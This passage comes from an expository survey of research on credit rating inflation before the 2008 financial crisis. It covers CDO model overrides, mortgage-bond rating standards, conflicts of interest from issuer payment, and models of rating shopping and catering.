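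Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If the final AAA share is near 75 percent in most deals, for whatever reason, deals with low model results will automatically show large additions. The pattern would also appear if a committee knew more than the model and sensibly corrected its extreme results. But additions based on better knowledge should have been harmless, and among CDOs of the same type and year, those with larger additions suffered worse downgrades by July 2009.

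Griffin and Tang also tested whether the factors that agencies say they consider outside the model explained the adjustments. The manager's experience, insurance and emergency credit lines together explained less than 1 percent of the variation, once the researchers had accounted for the model's result and the amount of surplus collateral. Surplus collateral did matter, but in the wrong direction, since CDOs with more of it received smaller additions.

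A better defense of the adjustments is that the model covered only losses on the pool. A CDO also earns interest, which can cover some losses before they reach the tranches, so a AAA tranche may need less protection beneath it than the model implies. The agency allowed for this with a second test. The bank arranging the deal simulated its cash flows to find the break-even default rate, the highest loss on the pool at which the tranche would still receive everything it was due. To earn AAA, a tranche needed a break-even rate above the scenario default rate. The enlarged tranches had to pass this test too, so the additions did not break the agency's formal rule.

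Griffin and Tang found the break-even rates for 408 of the CDOs, and larger additions tended to go to those that passed the second test less comfortably. If strong cash flows were the reason for the additions, the opposite should have been true. The test was also less independent than it sounds, because the bank and the agency could go back and forth over the numbers until the deal passed. S&P relaxed the test in June 2006. The break-even rate had previously come from the worst simulated scenario, but S&P began letting banks use the 5th percentile for AAA tranches. Griffin and Tang acknowledged that a legitimate factor they could not observe might still explain the adjustments, but that factor would also have to make CDOs more likely to fail.

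Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, later studied whether pressure from competitors was behind such adjustments.

### Why the additions cannot explain the collapse

The CDOs in the sample held very different things, and the types with the largest additions were not the ones that failed most.

| What the CDO held | Number of CDOs | Actual AAA share | Average addition, in points | AAA tranches downgraded by mid-2009 |
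|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | 393 | 72.6% | 16.0 | 30.0% |
| Mortgage and other asset-backed securities | 373 | 79.8% | 8.1 | 78.6% |
| Corporate and other bonds | 96 | 72.8% | 10.4 | 24.0% |
| Other CDOs | 54 | 71.5% | 14.7 | 63.0% |

When the agency overrode its model, it raised the AAA share of corporate-loan CDOs by twice as much as that of mortgage CDOs, yet it had downgraded far fewer of the corporate-loan AAA tranches by mid-2009. If the agency had followed its model strictly, the average mortgage CDO would still have been about 72 percent AAA, with the remaining 28 percent in lower-ranking tranches. Hull and Alan White's calculations suggest that AAA tranches of this kind needed about 40 percent beneath them, even on fairly mild assumptions. Most of the AAA bonds in mortgage CDOs would therefore probably have failed even if the agency had never overridden its model.

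So the agency did inflate ratings, but in the product that did the most damage, a bad model mattered more than the agency's departures from it. That conclusion holds only if the agency chose the model's inputs honestly. An agency that wants a higher rating can override the model's result, but it can also enter a lower default correlation or better grades for the collateral, and comparing the model's result with the final rating would not reveal that.

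### Two standards for AAA

Another input is the highest default probability the agency will accept for each grade. Agencies publish these limits. Fitch's limit for a AAA CDO tranche over seven years, for example, was 0.08 percent. Griffin and Tang could see which limits their agency had entered for each CDO and compare them with the published ones.

Before April 2007, only about 1 percent of the AAA tranches met the published AAA limit. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang 2012), the journal version of the study, reported that 91.2 percent of AAA-rated CDOs met only the AA limit. From April 2007 onward, over 90 percent of new ratings at every grade met the published limit. The agency kept the old limits for CDOs it had already rated, so for at least eighteen months it monitored bonds with the same grade by two standards. Griffin and Tang searched for an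 announcement of the change and found none.

These ratings were inflated relative to the agency's published standards, but the pattern doesn't look like a series of favors to clients. Nearly all the deals had the same discrepancy, and for grades of BBB and below, the limits in use were stricter than the published ones. An outdated table that nobody had replaced would produce much the same result. The scenario default rates also suggest carelessness. They were identical at all 19 rating levels for 27 quite different CDOs, which would be almost impossible if someone had run the model on each one.

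The looser limits added only about 2.7 percentage points of AAA. Adding the average adjustment of 12.1 points gives 14.8, slightly more than the average gap of 14.4 points between the model's requirements for AAA and for BBB. Griffin and Tang therefore concluded that the average AAA tranche had only the protection appropriate to a BBB one. Some of the tranche was safer than that, and an issuer could have split off the safest part and sold it as a true AAA bond. But investors bought the tranche as the bank had structured it, and its first losses would come much sooner than its AAA rating implied.

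The 2009 working paper also estimated that the AAA tranches were worth 20.1 percent less than investors had paid, or $86.22 billion across the sample. The abstract of the 2012 version keeps the finding about BBB protection but drops the valuation. The later version is safer to rely on because the dollar figure assumed that investors would have bought all of these bonds at the usual BBB yields of the time, and the authors had pointed out that so much extra BBB debt would have pushed those yields up.

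### The monitoring team's figures

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared the work of two teams at the same agency to find out whether the other inputs were too generous. The ratings team dealt with the banks and graded new CDOs. The surveillance team, which had less contact with clients, checked the CDOs afterward using the same model. The comparison covered 355 CDOs that the surveillance team first reported on within 180 days of the rating.

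The surveillance team was more pessimistic. Its measure of default correlation was 14.9 percent higher on average, and it judged the collateral to be at least one notch worse in 36.8 percent of the CDOs and at least one notch better in only 9.9 percent. These differences raised the average scenario default rate from 32.5 percent of the pool to about 34 percent. The increase was small compared with the overrides, but many deals had little margin. Using the surveillance team's default rates and the original break-even rates, Griffin and Tang found that 19.7 percent of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that would have failed the agency's own test.

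The differences between the teams have several possible innocent explanations. An agency often rates a CDO before the manager has finished buying the collateral, and the final pool may be worse than planned. But the differences remained when the pool had been complete or nearly complete from the start. The teams also disagreed about deals that predated the mortgage market's deterioration in 2007. The time between the reports explains a little more. The collateral had worsened more when the gap was longer, but the difference in correlation was about the same after three months as after six.

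AAA tranches were later downgraded more severely where the surveillance team had raised the correlation more. The effect was modest. A one-unit rise in the agency's correlation measure roughly doubled the odds of a deeper downgrade, but the average rise was only 0.116 units, which corresponds to about 9 percent higher odds. Griffin and Tang's conference draft gave a considerably larger estimate, so the exact size is uncertain. The test is also somewhat circular, because the agency itself decides on downgrades, and a monitoring team that has already recorded weak figures for a CDO is more likely to recommend downgrading it.

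The surveillance reports came after the ratings, so they can't show what the ratings team knew about a particular CDO when rating it. They are better evidence of what the agency knew when it rated later deals. The gap in correlation was about zero in the early years and widened from 2005 to 2007. By then, the agency's own staff had found in a growing number of reports that recent CDOs were riskier than their ratings implied, but the agency kept using the more generous assumptions to rate new ones.

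Griffin and Tang suggest that the agency also ignored the warnings about existing CDOs. They confirmed that it had not downgraded the failing AAA tranches before the first surveillance report, but not how quickly it acted afterward, which would be better evidence.

### Mortgage bonds from 2001 to 2007

The best evidence on rating standards for RMBS comes from Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*. They studied nearly 90 percent of the subprime and Alt-A deals issued from 2001 to 2007, a sample of 3,144 deals backed by 12.1 million loans. (Alt-A loans fall between prime and subprime, and many required little proof of income.) They measured strictness by subordination, the share of a deal that ranks below a given grade. For loans of the same quality, more subordination means a stricter rating.

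The ratings contained information. Deals with riskier loans generally had more subordination, and deals with more subordination later had more defaults, as we would expect if the agencies were telling good pools from bad.

But the standards changed over time. Average subordination on subprime deals rose from 2001 to the end of 2004, then stayed roughly flat until mid-2007. The loans became much riskier during that second period, so flat protection amounted to a decline in standards. This is consistent with the increase in protection of about 30 percent between 2003 and 2006 that Moody's had cited to the Senate.

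The agencies had said that a grade should mean the same thing from year to year. Moody's wrote in 1999 that one of its goals was "to achieve stable expected default rates across rating categories and time". A drop in risk-adjusted subordination departs from that goal, but it's weaker evidence of inflation than the CDO overrides, because Ashcraft and colleagues measured risk with their own default model. The agencies may have honestly believed that the new loans were safer than that model implied.

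Ashcraft and colleagues also found that deals with many low-documentation loans, for which lenders had largely taken the borrower's word about income, did worse than their ratings implied. This was true of deals from every year between 2001 and 2007, and anyone could have seen it in performance data available before the crisis. An unexpected fall in national house prices cannot explain an error that had already shown up in the earlier deals. The agencies either failed to check their past ratings or checked them and did not act. The researchers did not think their results could settle whether the agencies' incentives were to blame.

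### How much AAA mortgage bonds actually lost

Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, conclude that, contrary to the usual story, the AAA ratings on RMBS were only modestly wrong. They also doubt that bad RMBS ratings were a major cause of the crisis. They tracked payments to the end of 2013 on all the RMBS issued up to 2008 without a guarantee from a federal mortgage agency. By then the AAA bonds had lost an average of 2.3 percent. Subprime AAA bonds did particularly well despite having the worst reputation, and a small share of the securities accounted for most of the losses. The study was still a working paper when they revised it in June 2026.

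A loss of 2.3 percent is small for an investor who had feared ruin, but it is more than 1,400 times the 0.0016 percent that Moody's benchmark allows an Aaa bond over five years. Taken at face value, it would put the average AAA bond at Ba1, the highest junk grade. That comparison is too harsh, though. The benchmark is an average over good times and bad, and these bonds went through a very bad time. (Many of them also had longer than five years in which to lose money.)

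A fairer test of the grade accounts for how rare such a crash is. Suppose AAA bonds lose 2.3 percent in a crash like this one and nothing otherwise. They would meet the Aaa benchmark only if such a crash happened no more than about once in 7,000 years. If it happened once in 75 years, roughly the time between the Great Depression and 2007, the expected loss over five years would be about 0.15 percent. That corresponds to A2 on Moody's scale, five notches below Aaa but still well within investment grade. The ratings were clearly too high by Moody's own benchmark, but most people who relied on them got nearly all their money back.

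These results fit reasonably well with the rest of the evidence. Hull also found the AAA ratings on RMBS fairly defensible. The 80 percent downgrade rate for Aaa RMBS from 2006 is much higher than the average loss of 2.3 percent because downgrades are revised forecasts, not losses, and 2006 was one of the worst years. Ashcraft and colleagues' finding that standards fell is also compatible with small AAA losses, since a thick layer of protection can shrink and still be enough.

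Ospina and Uhlig's reassuring figure does not cover the lower tranches of RMBS or the CDOs that banks built from them. In the 2010 version of their paper, Benmelech and Dlugosz attributed 42 percent of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide to CDOs of mortgage and other asset-backed securities. By October 2008, Citigroup, AIG and Merrill Lynch had together written down $93.4 billion on these CDOs.

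## Whether payment by issuers caused the inflation

Issuers paid for every rating that Griffin and Tang examined, so their results cannot show whether the agency would have been stricter if someone else had paid. A conflict of interest is a standing incentive to reach a particular verdict regardless of the evidence. An agency that issuers hire and pay has that incentive on every deal, including the deals it rates strictly. The incentive does not always produce bias, because an analyst can ignore it.

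The fee arrangements for mortgage securities strengthened the incentive. According to a 2008 SEC document quoted in *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015), an agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes received a breakup fee for the work it had done. An issuer that disliked a preliminary grade could therefore drop the agency and pay it little or nothing.

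An ideal test would have the same analysts rate the same bond twice, with a different customer paying each time. Researchers have had to settle for comparing how agencies with different payment models rate the same debt, or how one agency treats clients that bring it different amounts of business. In either comparison, a higher rating alone doesn't prove bias, because issuers give the agencies they hire private information, which might show that a bond is safer than outsiders think. Researchers therefore also need to check later defaults. If the higher ratings were justified, those bonds should default no more often than others with the same grade.

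### When S&P began charging issuers

For about four years in the early 1970s, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. Jiang and colleagues compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

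The higher ratings lowered the interest rate that issuers had to offer by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that probably brought higher fees or that had lower credit quality. If S&P had simply changed its methods in 1974, there would be no obvious reason for the increases to depend on the fees.

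*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same period and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It found that a more optimistic rating from an issuer-paid agency predicted higher profits at the rated company. After adopting issuer-pay, agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to an agency that investors paid. On this reading, S&P's ratings rose because companies had started giving it more information.

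Both accounts could be partly right, since S&P may have become better informed and more generous at the same time. However, better information alone should lower some ratings and raise others. It would raise the average only if companies were safer than S&P had thought, or if they passed on mostly good news. The link with fees is easier to explain as bias. But the default evidence favors better information, and predicting default is the main purpose of a rating. The 1970s data are therefore good evidence that who pays affects ratings, but weaker evidence that issuer-pay makes them worse.

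### Large and small clients in the mortgage boom

Issuers of mortgage securities had more bargaining power than issuers of corporate bonds, because a few firms brought so many of the deals. From 2000 to 2006, ten issuers accounted for between 55 and 68 percent of new privately issued mortgage securities each year, according to *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011). At the peak of the market, Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from rating pooled securities. If the agencies were giving in to pressure, they should have given in more to a lender like Countrywide than to one that brought them one deal a year.

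He and colleagues measured an issuer's size by its share of the previous year's deals, and first compared how much of each deal was AAA. In 2000, the median deal had about the same AAA share for large and small issuers, but by 2006 the share was about 10 percentage points higher for large issuers. Most of that gap disappeared after they adjusted for differences between the deals. An issuer with a tenth of the market then had only 1.5 to 2 percentage points more AAA than a very small one.

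Even this smaller difference disappeared when they compared each issuer only with itself in other years. They pointed out that this comparison discards most of the useful variation, because firms like Countrywide and Lehman Brothers were among the largest issuers every year. That objection is reasonable, but the result on AAA shares is still fairly weak.

The evidence from investors is stronger. In a boom year like 2006, a AAA tranche from an issuer with a tenth of the market had a yield spread (the extra interest over a benchmark rate) about 13 percent, or about 19 basis points, larger than a similar AAA tranche from a very small issuer. The difference was still about 10 percent in comparisons within the same issuer. In quieter years there was no significant difference. So investors apparently trusted a AAA rating less when the issuer was a big client, but only during the boom.

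Later prices fit the same pattern. By April 2009, AAA tranches that large issuers had sold during the boom had lost about 10 percentage points more of their value than similar tranches from small issuers. When the researchers compared each issuer only with itself, the link between issuer size and losses held for lower-rated tranches but not for AAA ones.

An issuer's size might also be a sign of reckless lending rather than bargaining power, and the agencies may have honestly missed how bad the biggest issuers' loans were. The six largest issuers of 2006 were Countrywide, GM's finance arm, Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, and by He and colleagues' account all six failed in the crisis. He and colleagues had too little data on the loans to rule this explanation out. But investors had begun to price in the risk before the crash by demanding more interest from these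 issuers, even though they had less information than the agencies did.

The extra interest also casts some doubt on the idea that issuers and agencies fooled everyone. An extra 19 basis points a year would cover an extra 10 percent loss about once every fifty years, which is not an absurd price for the risk of a housing crash.

### One issuer, several agencies

Researchers can rule out an issuer's recklessness as the explanation by comparing how different agencies treat the same issuer, since it is equally reckless whichever agency it hires. Banks differ in how they divide their business among agencies. Between 1999 and 2011, Bank of America gave S&P 76 percent more securities to rate, by value, than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two agencies equal amounts. If agencies favor their best clients, Bank of America should have received more favorable ratings from S&P than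 from Fitch, after allowing for any general difference between the agencies.

Efing and Hau tested this idea on 672 deals, of which 620 were European. They translated each tranche's rating into the yield spread that investors typically demanded for that grade, then averaged the spreads across the deal. They controlled for how many of the underlying loans were overdue, and for insurance and other protection. An agency that received about four times as much of an issuer's business gave ratings that implied a spread about 4 basis points lower, compared with an average spread of 10 basis points. The effect was nearly three times as strong in 2004 to 2006 as in ordinary years. It was also stronger for deals with many tranches, where outsiders would find favoritism harder to spot. The pattern held for all three agencies, though it was somewhat weaker for Moody's.

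The simple averages for each agency's largest clients are also informative. The late-loan figures cover fewer deals than the others and count loans that were at least 90 days overdue about nine months after the deal.

| | Moody's | S&P | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deal ranking below AAA, all clients | 33.1% | 35.0% | 24.2% |
| Share of deal ranking below AAA, top 5% of clients | 24.5% | 26.9% | 16.8% |
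| Late loans, all clients | 1.24% | 1.60% | 1.58% |
| Late loans, top 5% of clients | 1.55% | 2.19% | 2.03% |

The largest clients had less protection beneath their AAA tranches even though more of their loans were late.

This design rules out reckless issuers as the explanation, but favorable ratings might still have attracted the business rather than resulted from it. An issuer will take more of its business to an agency that happens to rate its deals favorably, even if that agency never bends its standards. Efing and Hau measured business over the twelve months around each deal, so their measure includes business that came after the rating. They got similar results with other time windows, but those windows also included later deals.

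Some of the best evidence comes from India, where regulators in 2010 required agencies to disclose which issuers also bought other services from them, such as advice on managing risk. Affiliates of S&P and Moody's sold most of these services. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) used the disclosures to study 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015. Many companies had ratings from several agencies, so Baghai and Becker could compare ratings of the same company in the same year. An agency that also sold the company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that did not, and the gap grew with the amount the company paid for them. The gap was about 0.8 notches for companies that another agency had rated just below a grade that mattered for regulation or contracts. That figure is less reliable because Baghai and Becker chose these companies by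 their ratings.

Companies that bought the services were also about 1 percentage point more likely to default within a year than other companies with the same rating, compared with an average default rate of 3.8 percent. If the agencies had raised these ratings because of favorable private information, the default rates should have been similar.

Only 473 of the companies ever bought such services, and the median payment was worth less than $8,000, which seems a small sum for an agency to compromise its ratings over. Baghai and Becker also could not tell whether the agencies were in effect selling higher ratings or their clients had learned from the consulting how to score well in the agencies' models. They cite an earlier American study by Butler and Cornaggia that found no significant link between fees and ratings, although its sample was small and its estimate imprecise.

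Research on long relationships between companies and rating agencies also raises the possibility that clients learn to game their ratings. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with an agency for longer had better ratings than their observable characteristics would predict, but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate what they told the agency or to pressure it. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds.

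### Agencies that investors pay

If payment by issuers caused the inflation, agencies funded by subscriptions should do better. Cornaggia and Cornaggia compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, a small agency that investors pay. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013) report in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* that Moody's was slower to reflect bad news. It was also more generous than Rapid Ratings mainly on bonds near the bottom of investment grade, which some regulated investors could not have bought at a lower rating. Jiang and colleagues describe Han Xia's comparison of agencies, which uses more recent ratings, as consistent with their own findings about the 1970s.

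These comparisons isolate the effect of payment less well than the one from the 1970s, because the agencies differ in more than who pays them. Moody's has a policy of not regrading large parts of the market whenever the economy turns, which explains some of its slowness. A small agency without that policy could be quicker regardless of who paid it.

A more basic objection is that investors can want inflated ratings too. Under the rules for American insurers, a company needed $1.30 of capital for every $100 of corporate bonds rated around BBB, but $4.60 for bonds rated around BB. An insurer trying to earn more without putting up more capital would therefore want bonds that are risky enough to have high yields but are rated as safe. An agency that insurers pay could please them by overrating those bonds.

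Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, looked for this at Egan-Jones, a US agency that charges investors. The main test covered 768 ratings of recently issued corporate bonds between 2013 and 2015. Fazeli sorted the bonds into four groups by yield spread within each regulatory category and controlled for factors such as the issuer's debts and profits. The highest-yielding bonds had only about a third of the odds of getting a worse category from Egan-Jones that the lowest-yielding bonds had, even though a high yield usually means that investors see more risk. Moody's ratings had no significant tilt of this kind, and the difference between the two agencies' treatment of yields was statistically significant.

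The finding is suggestive, but it comes from an unpublished draft, and some of the draft's other tests do not support it well. When Fazeli pooled both agencies' later ratings of similar bonds, the difference in how they treated high yields was no longer significant. Regulatory catering should have been most visible where one notch would cut an insurer's capital requirement. Egan-Jones was somewhat more likely to give a better rating just below the A range, but more likely to give a worse one just below investment grade. Fazeli also cites Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia, who found that Egan-Jones reacted faster than Moody's to changing conditions and that its ratings did not get materially worse after regulators recognized it.

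So Fazeli has not shown that investor-paid ratings are as inflated as issuer-paid ones. But the objection still changes how we should read the evidence against issuers. In India, and in the comparison of Moody's with Rapid Ratings, the extra generosity was greatest near grades that mattered to regulators. Issuers want those grades largely because regulated investors need them. The same was true of mortgage securities, since banks needed less capital for highly rated ones. The issuer paid the agency, but many buyers also gained from the higher grade and had little reason to complain.

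### Emails and official findings

Official inquiries agreed that the agencies had failed, but they emphasized different causes. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that payment by issuers had "seriously undermined the quality and integrity" of the ratings, and that the agencies had put profit and market share first. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations listed several causes that same year: models that lacked relevant mortgage data, unclear and subjective criteria, a failure to apply new models to old deals, and too few staff despite record revenues. The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, alleging that the firm had inflated ratings on hundreds of billions of dollars of CDOs to increase its profits and market share.

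Most of the Senate's list describes neglect, and issuer payment can cause neglect even if no analyst deliberately inflates a rating. In a theoretical model by Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, nobody can observe how hard an agency works, so its pay must depend on how its ratings turn out. Even when everyone designs that pay as well as they can, an agency hired by the issuer puts in less effort than one hired by investors, and its ratings are less accurate. The model assumes that investors are rational and know the issuer's incentives, so the result does not depend on fooling them.

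The internal messages are more vivid than the official findings but are weaker evidence of motive. The analyst who wrote about cows was complaining about a weak model, and the quoted words do not mention fees. Another email, which Baghai and Becker quote from the government's case against S&P, is directly about payment. Its writer, who evidently paid for ratings and made more money when they were higher, asked the agency, "How are you possibly supposed to be impartial????" This describes a conflict of interest well but does not identify a rating that anyone changed.

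An S&P memorandum from July 2004 is more informative because it describes a procedure. According to the Justice Department's complaint, which Efing and Hau quote, the memorandum gave a role in discussions of rating criteria to "Client Value Managers," who were responsible for S&P's commercial relationships with clients. Managers who help shape the criteria can loosen the ratings of many deals without contacting the analysts who work on them.

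The agencies replied that investigators had not shown misconduct by their analysts. They had a point, because the SEC had searched their emails and found very little. But an analyst who honestly applies criteria that her managers have already loosened will leave no incriminating email. The few embarrassing messages do establish that people at the agencies knew about the conflict. They are weak evidence of how often commercial pressure affected a rating, because they were the ones investigators had most reason to quote. The statistical comparisons are much better evidence of the conflict's effect on ratings.

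### How much of the blame the payer can bear

Defenders of issuer-pays argue that the ratings still worked. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the ratings contained information, but it is weak evidence against inflation, because safer bonds would still get higher ratings if an agency rated every bond five notches too high.

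A better argument is that issuers were also paying for corporate ratings in the same years, and those ratings became stricter. From 2002 to 2007, standards tightened by about 1.3 notches for investment-grade companies and by about one notch for speculative-grade ones, according to *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards*. The tightening began after accounting scandals had led investors to criticize the agencies and regulators to watch them more closely. So issuer payment does not always loosen standards. It seems to do more harm when a few clients bring much of the business, the products are complicated and the market is booming.

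Removing the prospect of new fees does not necessarily fix the ratings either. Issuance of subprime bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing in 2008, so S&P had practically no new subprime deals to win. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) describes how S&P was still slow to downgrade existing bonds. In April 2008, analysts at UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds behind a set of market indexes would lose at least some principal. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 as investment grade, including 24 as AAA, and more bonds eventually defaulted than UBS had predicted.

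Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better, because decades of easy fees had given the firm little reason to develop it. The evidence does not establish this, because S&P could still earn fees from the same banks on other kinds of debt, and each downgrade meant publicly admitting a mistake. Some of the UBS forecasts also come from Lucas's own reports at the time, so Lucas is not a neutral judge of who was right. Still, the episode is evidence against the view that ratings would become accurate as soon as the next fee stopped mattering.

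A rating agency's owners can also create conflicts of interest. After Moody's became a listed company in 2000, two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5 percent of its shares. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated companies in which the two shareholders had important investments more favorably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment. An agency paid by investors could have the same conflict.

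Most of the effects researchers have measured are small compared with the failures of 2007 and 2008. S&P's ratings rose by a fifth of a category in the 1970s, Indian agencies gave consulting clients an extra 0.3 notches, and large mortgage issuers got a AAA share perhaps 2 percentage points larger. By contrast, the agency Griffin and Tang studied added an average of 12 percentage points to the AAA share of its CDOs, and most of the top-rated CDO tranches from 2006 soon failed.

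But comparisons between clients probably understate the effect of issuer payment. They measure how much more an agency favored its big clients than its small ones, so they would miss any loosening of standards that applied equally to everyone. Efing and Hau likewise caution that the smaller issuers did not necessarily get accurate ratings. The 1970s comparison does measure a change in the general standard, but for ordinary corporate bonds, and none of these studies does so for mortgage CDOs.

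Issuer payment therefore probably deserves a substantial share of the blame for inflated ratings, especially on complicated deals for big clients during the boom. It is harder to blame for the collapse of the mortgage CDOs, because most of their AAA tranches would probably have failed even if the agency had followed its model exactly, and part of the demand for high grades came from regulated buyers. Issuer payment would deserve much more of the blame if it also led the agencies to neglect their models. The Senate's finding about staffing and Witt's story of the boss who would not pay for a better analyst both fit that explanation, but an agency paid by investors might have made the same savings.

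## Rating shopping and rating catering

Before the crisis, an issuer could ask several agencies for ratings and publish only the favorable ones. This practice, called rating shopping, can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. In rating catering, an agency rates more leniently to win or keep the issuer's business.

Rating shopping and rating catering can look identical from outside. Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission about refusing one "particularly questionable" CDO. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings the deal needed. If analysts at the other agency thought the deal was sound, the banker was shopping. If they saw the same problems and ignored them to earn the fee, the agency was catering. Forcing issuers to disclose every rating they had sought would expose shopping, but it would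 not make an inflated rating accurate.

### How honest ratings become inflated

Suppose an honest agency wrongly passes a bad security 20 percent of the time. If the issuer asks two such agencies, and their errors are independent, both will reject the security 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). In the other 36 percent, the issuer has at least one favorable rating to publish. In general:

chance of at least one pass = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of agencies)

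| One agency's error rate | Best of two | Best of three | Both of two must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 36% | 49% | 4% |

Investors who see only the published rating are worse off than the agencies' accuracy would suggest. Suppose half of all securities are bad, and each agency independently passes 20 percent of the bad ones and rejects 20 percent of the good ones. With a single agency, 20 percent of the securities that pass are bad. If issuers get ratings from two agencies and publish the better one, that share rises to 27 percent. With three agencies it reaches 33 percent, even though none of them has changed its standards.

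Requiring two favorable ratings helps a great deal when only two agencies exist, because a bad security gets both only 4 percent of the time. With three agencies, an issuer can publish the best two ratings and hide the third, which raises the figure to about 10 percent.

The arithmetic depends on the agencies' errors being independent. If all the agencies make the same mistake, a second opinion matches the first, and the issuer gains nothing by asking for it. Shopping therefore cannot explain errors that all three major agencies shared, such as underestimating how a national fall in house prices would hit many mortgage pools at once.

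### Why complexity makes shopping worthwhile

Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone does not explain why ratings of pooled securities were so wrong in the 2000s. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?*, proposed that the securities had become complex enough for issuers to profit from shopping for ratings.

For a simple bond, honest agencies reach nearly the same verdict, so an issuer gains little by hiding one. It gains more by publishing them all, because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. Complex securities leave more room for disagreement. In the table, a second opinion raises a bad security's chance of a good rating by only 5 percentage points when the error rate is 5 percent, but by 16 points when it is 20 percent. At some level of complexity, the gain from hiding a bad verdict outweighs the gain from reassuring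 investors, and issuers start to shop. They then have a reason to make their securities even more complex, to get a wider spread of ratings to choose from.

In this account, random errors produce a consistent upward bias even if the agencies are honest, but only if investors fail to notice the bias. Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that investors had learned to trust ratings when securities were simple, and needed time and data to discover that this had changed.

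Skreta and Veldkamp's evidence is that complex securities became much more common and then performed worse than simple ones with the same ratings. Issuance of CDOs built from other pooled securities, for example, grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. But honest modeling errors would produce the same pattern, since complex securities are also harder to model. Complexity also makes catering easier, as they acknowledge. When the guidelines leave room for judgment, an agency can give the rating the issuer wants and still defend it.

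### A model of an agency that can lie

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models both practices. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The agency receives a private signal about which kind it is, which is correct with probability q, where q is more than one half but less than 1. The agency then offers the issuer a rating, truthful or not. It collects its fee only if the issuer publishes the rating, and no issuer will pay to publish a bad one.

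Some investors are sophisticated and understand everyone's incentives, while the rest are trusting and believe any published rating. Trusting investors aren't necessarily foolish. They may be fund managers whose pay hardly depends on results, or whom regulations push toward highly rated bonds. If a highly rated investment defaults, investors learn whether the agency lied. If it did, it loses future business worth L.

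An agency with a bad signal can tell the truth and earn nothing now, or lie and collect the fee. The investment really is bad with probability q, and a bad investment defaults with probability p, so the agency inflates the rating if:

fee > q × p × L

Suppose the fee is $500,000, roughly what Griffin and colleagues give as the usual price of rating a large CDO. If the signal is right 90 percent of the time and bad investments default 20 percent of the time, a lie has an 18 percent chance of being exposed. The agency will be honest if getting caught would cost it more than about $2.8 million, which is very little for a firm the size of Moody's. But in a boom, bad investments may default only 1 percent of the time, and the threshold rises to about $56 million. If investors recognized only one lie in ten, it would be ten times higher still. Bolton and colleagues concede that their assumption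 of perfect detection after a default is "somewhat extreme", and the agencies' defense after 2008 was that they had made honest mistakes.

The fee is not fixed in the model. It depends on how much the issuer gains from a false good rating:

highest fee for an inflated rating = 2 × t × G − U

Here t is the share of investors who are trusting, G is the price per unit at which they will buy two units of a highly rated investment, and U is the price at which any investor will buy one unit of an unrated one. The issuer can sell two units to every trusting investor, but it loses the sophisticated investors, who would each have bought one unit if there were no rating. Under the model's assumptions, the fee can be positive only if more than half the market is trusting.

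Ratings inflation is most likely in a boom, when investors check less and bad investments take longer to fail. Better rating models could increase or reduce it. They make a lie more likely to be discovered, but they also make trusting investors willing to pay more for highly rated investments, which raises the fee an agency can earn by lying.

### Why two agencies can be worse than one

Bolton and colleagues show that adding a second agency can do harm even if both agencies always tell the truth, and even though two signals contain more information than one.

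If two agencies are each right 80 percent of the time, they will disagree about 32 percent of investments. In those cases, the issuer publishes the good rating and hides the bad one. A trusting investor who sees one good rating thinks the investment has an 80 percent chance of being good. The real chance is 50 percent, because the two ratings cancel out. The issuer then sets a price that only trusting investors will pay. Those investors buy too much, and sophisticated investors, who would have bought some at a fair price, buy nothing.

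If there is only one agency and it is honest, the issuer has no good rating to publish when the agency judges the investment to be bad. Trusting investors may still overpay because they don't infer from the missing rating that it was bad, but they do not mistake the investment for a good one.

Bolton and colleagues therefore conclude that one honest agency produces more total benefit than two. In an earlier version of the paper, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) reported the same result for the benefit to investors alone. If agencies lie whether there is one or two, adding the second doesn't change the total benefit.

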